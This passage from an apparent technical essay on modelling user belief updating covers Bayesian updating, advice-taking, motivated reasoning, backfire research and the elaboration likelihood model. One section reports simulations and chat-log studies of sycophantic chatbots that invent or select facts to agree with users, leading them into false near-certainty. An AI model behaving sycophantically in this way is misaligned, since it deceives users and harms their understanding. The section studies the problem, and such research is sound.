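The Doha figure is close to the 0.86 that the card experiment predicts for a signal of this accuracy. For political facts, β was 1.06 when the signal agreed with a participant's first belief and 0.59 when it contradicted it. The difference may arise because people want to reach a particular conclusion, in which case the equation needs a third term. Even so, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the truth on average on every statement.

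These averages predict individuals badly. Participants gave five answers about one statement in each political round, and in about 24% of those rounds their belief never changed. The regression's typical error was 2.36 in log odds, about three times the average response to a signal.

The estimate of δ also needs care because a designer who copies it into an update rule will apply it at every step. On the income question, participants started at 0.578 on average. After three true signals and one false one, in any order, an ideal Bayesian would be at 0.925. The fitted rule gives 0.81 if the false signal comes first and 0.55 if it comes last. Its average over all four orders is 0.71, close to the 0.735 that participants reported, so the rule does well at the task it was fitted to.

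The formula does badly on messages that contain no evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so only δ acts, and a user who was 90% sure of a claim about magnesium would fall to 79% after watching a cooking video. A few more videos would move her further toward 50%. Measurement error is probably part of the problem, because people's stated probabilities vary from one answer to the next, and this noise in the prior makes a regression underestimate δ. A user model should at least leave a belief unchanged when the message has nothing to do with it.

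### Whether every response is Bayesian

Critics often object that Bayesian models of people can fit anything if the modeller is free to choose the priors. Hill makes the related point that any pattern of learning is consistent with Bayes' rule if nobody has measured how probable people think the evidence is under each hypothesis. For example, a reader who expects a newspaper to lie about her party can take its bad news about the party as a good sign.

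The urn, card and computer experiments deal with most, but not all, of this by telling participants how reliable the signals are and by fixing or recording their priors. A participant who thought Hill's computer was right 69% of the time, rather than the stated 75%, would show a β of 0.73 even if she did the arithmetic perfectly. Constant distrust of this kind can't explain why contradicting signals had less effect than agreeing ones, but distrust that grew each time the computer contradicted her could.

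Augenblick and colleagues use a test that doesn't require known signals. If p is a person's belief, p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty. Averaged over many cases, a Bayesian's squared changes in belief must add up to the fall in her uncertainty:

average total of (change in p)² = average fall in p(1 − p)

Suppose a user's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, twice. The squared changes total 0.04, but her uncertainty is 0.25 both before and after. One person could do this by chance, but if users do it on average, they are overreacting to what they read. Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to over 5 million transactions in a sports-betting market and over 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little just before the outcome, which matches the card experiment.

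A platform that regularly asked users for their beliefs could run the same test without rating the evidence in every post. It would still have to assume that users judge their sources correctly on average, because a Bayesian who misjudges her sources can fail the test.

The cause of a low β matters for prediction mainly when the source of the evidence changes. If the low β reflects general caution, the value of 0.73 for a computer signal may also apply to a chatbot. If it reflects distrust of the computer, a user who trusts the chatbot more will move further.

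### From Bayes' rule to averaging

Many beliefs are about quantities. Suppose the user thinks magnesium adds about 10 minutes of sleep a night, and then reads a study that reports 30. Let m be her estimate and V the variance of her uncertainty about it, s the study's figure and N the variance of its error. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the posterior probability of a true value θ is proportional to:

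exp(−(θ − m)² / 2V) · exp(−(s − θ)² / 2N)

This is highest where (θ − m)/V = (s − θ)/N. Solving for θ gives her new estimate:

new estimate = m + w(s − m), where w = V / (V + N)

If V and N are equal, w is 0.5 and she moves to 20 minutes. She moves the same fraction of the way however surprising the study is, so a report of 300 minutes would take her to 155. Real people, however, tend to ignore opinions far from their own when they receive several.

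The fraction also shrinks as she learns. Her variance falls to (1 − w)V after the first study, so equally good later studies move her a third of the way to their results, then a quarter, and so on. A constant fraction is Bayesian only if the true value keeps changing, which makes old evidence less relevant. For a constant w of 0.1, the true value would have to drift between messages with a variance of about 1% of N. The mere-exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues has the same form, with a constant step of 0.1 towards each item shown. So a designer who sees a user move steadily towards what the feed shows can't tell from the movement alone whether she is learning or has merely become used to it.

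Psychologists measure w directly with an advice task. A participant estimates the distance between two cities, say, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). At that weight, someone who estimates a distance at 400 km and hears an adviser say 500 km settles on 439 km. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.39 suits someone who expects the adviser's errors to have about 1.6 times the variance of their own. The average is probably somewhat too high, because there are signs of publication bias and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

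The weight people give to advice also varies a great deal. The variance between and within studies implies a prediction interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.71. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whom the researchers presented as good, 0.37 to advisers with no particular reputation, and only slightly less, 0.32, to advisers presented as poor. For advisers with no particular reputation, the weight was higher on matters of opinion (0.55) than on questions with a correct answer (0.35).

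An average of 0.39 can come from people who move very different distances. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people ignored the advice, adopted it completely or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and complete adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised. This mix affects a penalty that squares the distance moved. The average squared distance is 0.15 if everyone moves 0.39 of the way, but 0.39 if 39% of people adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it.

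Norman Anderson's information integration theory applied averaging to attitudes. It treats an attitude as a weighted average of an initial impression and everything the person has since learned:

attitude = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here each s is how favourable a piece of information is and each w is its weight. Suppose all the weights are equal, the initial impression is 50 on a 100-point scale, and the user reads two reviews worth 90 each. Her attitude is then about 77. Two more reviews worth 60 lower it to 70, although both are favourable. Anderson found that people judging someone from a list of traits also gave lower ratings when mildly favourable traits were added to very favourable ones. A Bayesian's log odds, by contrast, rise with any evidence in favour of a claim. The same lukewarm post could therefore make the user more confident that magnesium works and less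 fond of it.

Morris DeGroot's 1974 model applies averaging to groups. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and other people's, using fixed weights. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, the group normally reaches a consensus. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each person's initial opinion, which allows disagreement to last. Suppose a user starts at 0 and gives a weight of 0.39 to a feed that always expresses the opinion 1. In DeGroot's model, she reaches 0.99 after ten rounds. If her initial opinion keeps 10% of the weight in every round, she settles at about 0.78.

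### Repeated and selected evidence

DeGroot's user keeps moving because she counts the same opinion as new every time. This mistake is just as easy to make with log odds. Suppose five posts all report the same magnesium trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. A user who starts at 0.20 should move to 0.43, but if she treats the posts as five separate trials, she moves to 0.98. A β of 0.73 lowers this only to 0.93, so a user who underreacts to each post can still overreact to the whole feed.

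Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for this error by showing people overlapping reports. Suppose four independent estimates are 10, 2, 2 and 2, with an average of 4. Participants saw the first estimate directly, but a computer averaged each of the others with the first before showing it, so the messages were 10, 6, 6 and 6. Participants had enough information to undo the overlap, but many averaged the messages, which gives 7 in this example. A user model therefore has to keep track of where messages come from as well as how many there are.

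A source that chooses what to show creates a different problem, because the meaning of a report depends on what the source would otherwise have shown. Suppose each study of magnesium is favourable with probability 0.6 if the tablets work and 0.4 if they don't. A favourable study chosen at random has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if the feed selects from two studies and shows a favourable one whenever there is one, the user will see a favourable study with probability 0.84 if the tablets work and 0.64 if they don't, so the ratio falls to 1.31. With ten studies to choose from, the ratio is 1.006 and the favourable study is almost no evidence. A user who doesn't know how the feed selects studies will still use a ratio of 1.5, and so will overestimate the evidence even though every study she reads is genuine.

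### A source that agrees with the user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts with a belief of 0.50 in each of two opinions and assumes that every reply is impartial. In each round she voices one of the opinions, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π it replies sycophantically, giving whatever reply most supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.

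Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false opinion. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common even at a π of 0.1, and at a π of 1 it happened in half the conversations, because the chatbot amplified whichever opinion the user voiced first. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often.

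The assumptions also show when a false belief can sustain itself. Once the user is nearly certain of the false opinion, 40% of impartial replies and all sycophantic replies support it. Her log odds keep drifting toward the false opinion on average if more than half of all replies support it, which happens when the sycophancy rate π is above about 0.17. If the chatbot can select facts but not invent them, it finds a supporting one 64% of the time, and the threshold rises to about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%, above both thresholds.

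They then simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but has to infer π from the conversation. She was misled much less often. Her risk was still above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined at higher π because heavy flattery was easy to spot. A chatbot limited to true facts misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

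The informed user's risk of reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a false claim is at most about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. This is because the average odds a Bayesian gives to a false claim stay where they started, in this case at 1, if she understands her source correctly. If more than one conversation in 99 took her to 99 to 1, the average would be higher than 1. The naive user's risk reaches 50%, so most of the danger in this model comes from not allowing for flattery. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

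Knowing about flattery may not protect real users as well. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chatbot delusions were widely reported, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who had been through such spirals and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. That figure can't be used to estimate π, because the logs come from people who had already been harmed, and because praising a user is not the same as selecting evidence.

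If people also neglect their priors, they may resist better than the ideal user that Chandra and colleagues regard as an upper limit. With Hill's averages of 0.61 and 0.73, a user would never become more than 68% confident, however many supporting facts of this strength she received. To reach 99%, she would need replies with a likelihood ratio of nearly 12 in every round. Some people become almost certain of outlandish things in long conversations, so a δ of 0.61 per message is probably too low for them. A designer who used it would simulate users who barely respond to sustained flattery, and would set the penalty for flattery far too low.

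## Motivated reasoning and resistance to unwelcome evidence

The two multipliers, on the prior and on the evidence, don't account for what a person wants to be true. Suppose the magnesium user has just bought a year's supply of tablets. She wants the claim to be true, so a trial that finds no benefit is bad news. Motivated reasoning means processing such evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people do this by searching memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different facts. But Kunda also argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't.

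Writers often use "motivated reasoning" for three different findings. Suppose a user believes that certain tablets work and reads about a trial that found they don't. If she calls this trial badly designed but would call an equally good favourable trial sound, she shows biased assimilation. If it moves her belief less than the favourable trial would have, she shows resistance. If it makes her more confident in the tablets, the trial has backfired. Only resistance and backfire concern the user model's update rule. A user can call a trial poor and still become less confident in the tablets because of it, so a designer who sees angry comments under a correction can't conclude that the correction failed.

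### A term for what the user wants

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, modelled a motive as if it were one more piece of evidence. Added to the equation for imperfect Bayesians, it gives:

log posterior odds = δ · log prior odds + β · log likelihood ratio + φm

Here m is how much more the user wants the claim to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible she is to such wishes. Thaler's version sets δ and β to 1.

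With those values, suppose φm is 0.2. A favourable trial with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her log odds by 1.10 + 0.20 = 1.30, while an equally strong unfavourable one lowers them by only 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.90, so she resists the unfavourable evidence. Backfire requires the motive to outweigh the evidence, which happens here only if the unfavourable result is less than 1.22 times as probable when magnesium fails as when it works. A small motive therefore predicts resistance to most unfavourable evidence, and backfire only when that evidence is very weak.

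### The experiments that made the case

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design and results in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms and replies. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Supporters reported that their own views had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Psychologists use the term attitude polarization for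 cases like this, where two groups see the same mixed evidence and move further apart.

A less famous result in the same data is that both camps reported moving with the evidence when they had seen only a card stating a study's finding, before they read its details and criticisms. The pro-deterrence card moved supporters by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4 towards the death penalty. The other card moved supporters by 0.7 and opponents by 0.9 away from it.

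Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought that later researchers had failed to find polarization because their materials were too bland. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups and gave them to 126 students in one study and 136 in another. The students rated four arguments on each side and were repeatedly told to set their feelings aside. Those with strong views or good political knowledge still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent 25% to 50% longer reading opposing ones. When the students listed their thoughts, most of those about opposing arguments were criticisms.

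In a separate task, the students could choose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable third chose like-minded sources 70% to 75% of the time. This selection belongs in the behaviour rule of a user model. If a designer puts it in the update rule instead, the simulated user will seem to resist arguments that the real user never read.

Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes directly, before and after students read the arguments. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became about 27% more extreme. But that group had only 44 members, and the experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between. Answering a second time may itself make people more consistent, and consistent answers to related questions add up to a more extreme score.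 In three of the four data sets, answers to the six attitude questions were more consistent with one another the second time.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler named the backfire effect in 2010. In their experiments, people read news reports containing a misleading claim, and some also read a correction. After reading a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, some conservatives believed more strongly that the weapons had existed. Velez and Liu (2024) note in *Confronting Core Issues* that in a follow-up, the effect appeared only among conservatives who rated Iraq the country's most important issue, a subgroup that Nyhan and Reifler identified after seeing the data.

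### The search for backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues. They could not reproduce it, and corrections generally made beliefs more accurate. Kathryn Haglin repeated another Nyhan and Reifler study, from 2015, and did not find its backfire effect either.

Guess and Coppock reran the death penalty experiment. The 118 people who read the original mixture of evidence behaved much as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 4.1 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Both camps again said their views had hardened. Guess and Coppock object to inferring from the 1979 study that the evidence polarized its readers. Everyone in that study read both reports, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of either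 one, and the students described their own change instead of stating their attitude before and after reading. Several other teams repeated the study with before-and-after measures, and none found polarization.

The new experiment also randomly assigned other participants to different amounts of evidence on each side. Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on the minimum wage and gun control. The table gives some estimates from these experiments, adjusted for participants' earlier attitudes and other characteristics. The wage figures show how much a full dose of video arguments changed people's preferred minimum wage, in dollars. The deterrence figures show how much one research report changed belief that the death penalty reduces crime, on a seven-point scale.

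| Outcome and group | Information in favour | Information against |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage: Democrats | +1.51 | −1.38 |
| Minimum wage: independents | +1.22 | −1.04 |
| Minimum wage: Republicans | +0.80 | −1.05 |
| Deterrence: liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Deterrence: moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Deterrence: conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |

Every group moved in the direction of the information. On the minimum wage, Democrats and Republicans both moved slightly less in response to unwelcome arguments, but the differences were well within the error of the estimates. On deterrence, liberals and conservatives both moved more in response to the unwelcome report than to the welcome one. This may be a limit of the scale, since someone who already strongly agrees has little room to agree more.

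Guess and Coppock found one statistically significant backfire effect across all the subgroups they examined, in the gun control experiment. It was marginal and did not survive a correction for the number of tests. It also appeared among people who thought gun control was unimportant, which is the opposite of what theories of motivated reasoning predict.

Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* extends this pattern to many survey experiments. People moved towards the evidence by about the same amount whatever their starting views, so the gap between camps stayed roughly as wide as before. This explains how two groups can learn from the same news for years and still disagree. Coppock's experiments left out cues about which groups supported which positions. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand later added such cues by telling participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe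 Biden, disagreed with the persuasive message they read. The messages worked almost as well as they did without the cues.

Velez and Liu tested for backfire on the issues people cared about most, since issues that matter to the country may not matter much to the person taking the survey. They asked each participant to name their most important issue, and a language model, GPT-3, wrote arguments about it. In two experiments people read a mixture of short arguments on both sides, and in a third they read a paragraph opposing their view. None of the three produced polarization, and some participants became less certain or less extreme.

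Velez and Liu then had the model attack people's positions harshly, and attitudes became more extreme. They had also switched to attitude scales with more room at the ends, which could have produced this result. That is unlikely, because their last experiment used the new scales for both a civil and a vitriolic argument, and only the vitriolic one made attitudes more extreme. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reports a similar pattern, although there hostility weakened the effect of evidence without reversing it.

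### Motivated numeracy

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reported that the people who reason best were the most biased, as might be expected if people reason towards what they want. The researchers gave 1,111 people a small table of results to interpret, and told some that it came from a trial of a skin cream and others that it came from a study of a handgun ban. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of those without it, but a hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 would conclude the opposite.

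People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability to protect the views of their group.

Others have had trouble repeating this result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read the data in line with their politics, but did not find that numeracy made this worse. *Key Insight* (2017), on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, discussed whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that small convenience samples were unsuitable for the test because they don't represent typical Americans.

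Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) met that condition in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand was suitable. Across five political topics, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, but numeracy had almost no effect on the size of that gap. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was if anything smaller among the more numerate.

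The 2024 experiment on policy data, with 1,000 adults, also found no motivated numeracy when it grouped people by political identity, but it did when it grouped them by their prior attitude to the policy. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people's judgements matched their attitudes, but its evidence on whether numeracy made those judgements worse was inconclusive. A designer therefore has good reason to model the political gap but little reason to make it widen with a user's numeracy.

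The gap seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Many people may rely on what they already think when the arithmetic is too much trouble. In a feed, a chart that shows its conclusion clearly should then meet less resistance than a table that readers have to work out themselves.

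### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Relying on prior beliefs is different from believing what one wants, but the two can be hard to tell apart in experiments. Critics of the motivational view raised this problem in the 1970s, as Kunda acknowledged, and Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand restated it in 2020 for studies of politics. They note that researchers usually look for a motive by showing the same evidence to two political groups and comparing the responses. Because participants aren't randomly assigned to parties, the groups differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, as well as in what they want. If those other differences can produce the same responses, the comparison can't show that wishes were responsible.

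Bayes' rule can produce biased assimilation even when a user has no wish for a particular answer. Suppose a user is 90% sure that magnesium works and thinks that any new trial has an even chance of being sound. A sound trial gives the right answer nine times in ten, and a flawed one is right half the time. If the trial finds a benefit, she should think it 62% likely to be sound. If it finds none, she should think it only 26% likely to be sound. A sceptic who is 10% sure that magnesium works should judge the two trials the other way round. Neither of them resists the evidence, however. The trial that finds no benefit takes the believer from 0.90 to 0.79 and the sceptic from 0.10 to 0.05, which is the same step of 0.85 in log odds.

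Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that the same evidence can move the beliefs of two ideal Bayesians in opposite directions. Suppose a website reports that magnesium tablets don't help people sleep. An honest site would publish this with probability 0.2 if the tablets work and 0.8 if they don't. A site paid by a maker of sleeping pills would publish it with probability 0.9 if the tablets work, because working tablets threaten the sponsor's sales, and 0.6 if they don't. Two users both start with a probability of 0.50 that the tablets work. One thinks the site is 90% likely to be honest, and after reading the report she lowers her estimate to 0.26. The other thinks it is 10% likely to be honest, and he raises his to 0.57. An observer who knew only their views on magnesium would call his response backfire.

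Randomly assigning party labels doesn't solve the problem, because a label can give people information as well as appeal to their loyalty. A voter who has usually agreed with her party learns something from its endorsement of a policy, even if she doesn't want the party to be right.

One reply is to measure prior beliefs and adjust for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the advantage for congenial answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so the measured beliefs explained little of it. However, a single survey question measures a belief imperfectly and does not measure trust, so the adjustment may be too small. It may instead be too large if a person's beliefs partly result from earlier wishful thinking, because adjusting for them then removes some of the effect of motive along with the effect of evidence.

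Thaler avoided the adjustment by giving people messages that contained no evidence. Participants first guessed a number, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message stating that the true answer was above or below their guess, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they considered both directions equally likely, a Bayesian would have no reason to trust or distrust the source after either message, and neither would someone who underweights their priors or the evidence.

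The 897 participants with a party preference rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source (standard error 0.6 points). The effect appeared separately in eight of the nine political topics, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed it. Participants also trusted false messages more than true ones on the political topics, because their initial guesses tended to err in the direction they favoured and the false messages pointed further in that direction. The design depends on people accurately reporting the middle of their beliefs, but Thaler checked for misreporting and found it unlikely to explain the results.

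If judgements centre on 0.50, a gap of 9 points means 0.545 for a welcome message and 0.455 for an unwelcome one, which puts φm at about 0.18. Wanting something to be true then has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, much weaker than the ratio of 3 in Hill's computer signals. Earlier experiments compared responses to good and bad news about, for example, participants' own test scores. Thaler lists three that found a stronger response to good news and five that did not, as one would expect if the effect is small and the studies are imprecise.

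Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that worked with ordinary political information. They relied on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which two pieces of information arrive does not affect the final belief. They showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals, each with a reason for or against it and examples of politicians on both sides. If learning the party line makes people want a proposal to be good or bad, it should affect how they interpret the reason only when they learn the party line first.

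The order in which participants received the two pieces of information made no difference. But they rated reasons that matched their own views about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their party's endorsement moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason. A Bayesian who trusted the party would also respond in both of these ways. The test can't detect a motive that influenced participants before they received either piece of information, so it is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it may seem.

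A second experiment replaced the endorsements with an assignment to argue for or against the proposal. People assigned to argue for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. When they knew their side before reading the information, the difference rose to nearly 12%. About half of the increase built up while they were reading. Kunda had described a similar pattern in older work by Philip Tetlock, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if he told them before they saw the information. A user may therefore have a stronger motive to reach a particular conclusion when asking an assistant for help preparing for a debate than when asking it an idle question.

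### What to write in the model

By default, both camps should move in the same direction by a similar amount. For attitudes, this means adding the same number of scale points to each. For beliefs, it means adding the same amount to each camp's log odds, which changes the probability less for someone who is nearly certain. Adding 0.4 moves a user from 0.50 to 0.60 but from 0.90 only to 0.93, so a designer who compared only the probabilities could mistake an ordinary response for resistance.

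The motive term needs a wide range that includes zero. Thaler's estimate of 0.18 comes from Americans with a party preference answering questions chosen to divide the parties. Little and Nunnari found no sign of a motive when people only evaluated proposals. Hill found a gap between responses to signals that agreed with people's first beliefs and signals that contradicted them, equal to a term of about 0.26 at the one signal strength he used. That is an upper guide at best, because believing something at first isn't the same as wishing it were true. A range from 0 to 0.4 would cover all three results. Most users have little at stake in a claim like the one about magnesium, so the term should start near zero for such claims.

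How often a model applies the motive term matters more than the term's exact size. Suppose a feed shows a user fifteen posts in favour of a claim and fifteen equally strong posts against it. The evidence cancels out, but if every post also adds a motive of 0.18, her log odds rise by 5.4, which moves her belief from 0.50 to over 0.99. Thaler measured the response to one message per question, so that experiment doesn't support adding the term thirty times. Doing so also predicts polarization that Guess and Coppock looked for and did not find. Until someone measures motives over many messages, it is safer to count the motive once for each claim.

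The motive term also needs a cap, because even a single motive of 0.18 reverses the effect of very weak evidence. A designer can cap the motive at the size of the evidence's effect, so that an unwelcome post moves the user a little or not at all, but not backwards. The model then can't reproduce Thaler's finding that people respond to messages containing no evidence, but it agrees with the much larger body of experiments in which people responded to arguments and corrections.

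A mistaken backfire term would do more harm than a slightly wrong φm. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a false claim and the feed could show her a correction. If the model predicts that the correction will make her surer, an impact penalty counts it as damage and the feed withholds it. Everyone who believes the claim is then cut off from evidence that would probably have changed their minds. The term should stay at zero unless there is evidence of backfire in that setting, and the best evidence so far is for vitriolic attacks on views that people care about deeply. A platform that can detect such attacks could add a backfire term only when a correction comes with insults.

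## The elaboration likelihood model

Two users who both hope that magnesium works can still respond differently to the same post if one reads it closely and the other only glances at it. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, around this difference. Elaboration is the amount of careful thought a person gives to a message's arguments. The more people elaborate, the more their attitudes depend on how good the arguments are and the less they depend on peripheral cues, such as an attractive speaker or a famous name, which can persuade people without any thought about the arguments.

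The theory was a response to confusing findings. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) recalls that nearly every variable psychologists had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even expert speakers sometimes persuaded people less than inexpert ones. These results need not conflict if the people in the experiments were thinking about the messages to different degrees.

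### Motivation and ability

A person elaborates only if she is both motivated and able to. She is more motivated if the topic affects her personally or if she has a high need for cognition, a lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Distraction, difficult wording and ignorance of the subject reduce her ability. Someone about to buy magnesium may want to weigh up a trial report but be unable to follow the statistics, so she may have to rely on the doctor's name at the top.

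In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people persuaded by the central route think about the arguments, while people persuaded by the peripheral route rely on cues. They compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and works out which option is right, while the other hasn't studied and guesses from supposed patterns, such as "a" seldom being the answer. The second student may be thinking hard, but this doesn't count as elaboration because the thinking isn't about the subject. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and most people are somewhere between them.

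Elaboration can also be biased. A couple choosing a mortgage want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it, so they can weigh the offers fairly. Parents who wonder whether their children are delinquents have much more trouble weighing the evidence fairly. The theory therefore treats motivated reasoning as a bias in the thoughts people have about a message.

The same feature of a message can play several roles. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The reasons are arguments for older smokers worried about their health, while the rugged scenery is an argument for teenage smokers who care about their image. For non-smokers, the same features are cues: older ones may briefly like the brand because the mountains are pretty, and teenage ones because twenty reasons sounds like a lot. A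 feature can also change how much people think. In one experiment, rhetorical questions made uninvolved people think more about a message but interrupted involved people who were already thinking about it.

### Neighbouring theories

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model closely resembles the elaboration likelihood model, more than any other theory does. Chaiken (1980) found that people who cared about an issue changed their opinions slightly more after hearing five arguments from an unlikable speaker than after hearing one from a likable speaker. People who cared less were swayed more by the likable speaker, and the difference was larger. Chaiken's systematic processing resembles the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule, such as "people I like are usually right". It is narrower than the peripheral route, which also includes cues that work by simple association.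 In later versions of the model, Chaiken emphasized that people can use both kinds of processing at once, and that they stop thinking when they feel confident enough.

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued that there is only one process of persuasion. On their view, "an expert recommends it" is evidence just as a trial result is, because the reader reasons from a belief that experts tend to be right. Most experiments put the source in one short line and the arguments in a long text, so unmotivated readers take in only the source. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and difficult, it had more effect on involved people. A designer who accepts this view would represent how much effort each piece of information takes to read, and would not need separate terms for arguments and cues.

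Some economic models of engagement also divide the user in two. In the model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, an impulsive system keeps the user scrolling when a more reflective one would stop. The two systems have different preferences, which stay fixed, and the model describes which system controls her behaviour, so it belongs in a behaviour rule. Petty and Cacioppo's theory belongs in the update rule because both of its routes change a single attitude.

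### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording which proposed that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The researchers presented the task as a check on the recording's broadcast quality and varied three things:

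- **Involvement.** Half the students learned that the changes under discussion would start the following year, and half that they would start in ten years.
- **Source.** The report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.
- **Arguments.** Each recording gave eight arguments. The strong set relied on statistics, such as a reversal of falling test scores at universities with the exam. The weak set relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

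The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam, in standard deviations.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the Commission was more persuasive than the school class by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the difference between arguments shrank to 0.3 and the difference between sources grew to 0.7. Both changes were statistically significant, though the change for sources was barely so (F = 3.92, with a threshold of about 3.91).

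Petty and colleagues later asked 18 students for their opinion without playing them anything. These students averaged −0.18, which served as a baseline. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about next year's exam differed significantly from this baseline. Weak arguments from the school class may have made students less favorable to the exam, but the experiment was too small to show this.

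### The theory as a weighted sum

Petty and Cacioppo didn't write their theory as an equation. The simplest one that matches it gives arguments a weight that rises with elaboration and cues a weight that falls:

attitude = b + e · A · q + (1 − e) · C · s

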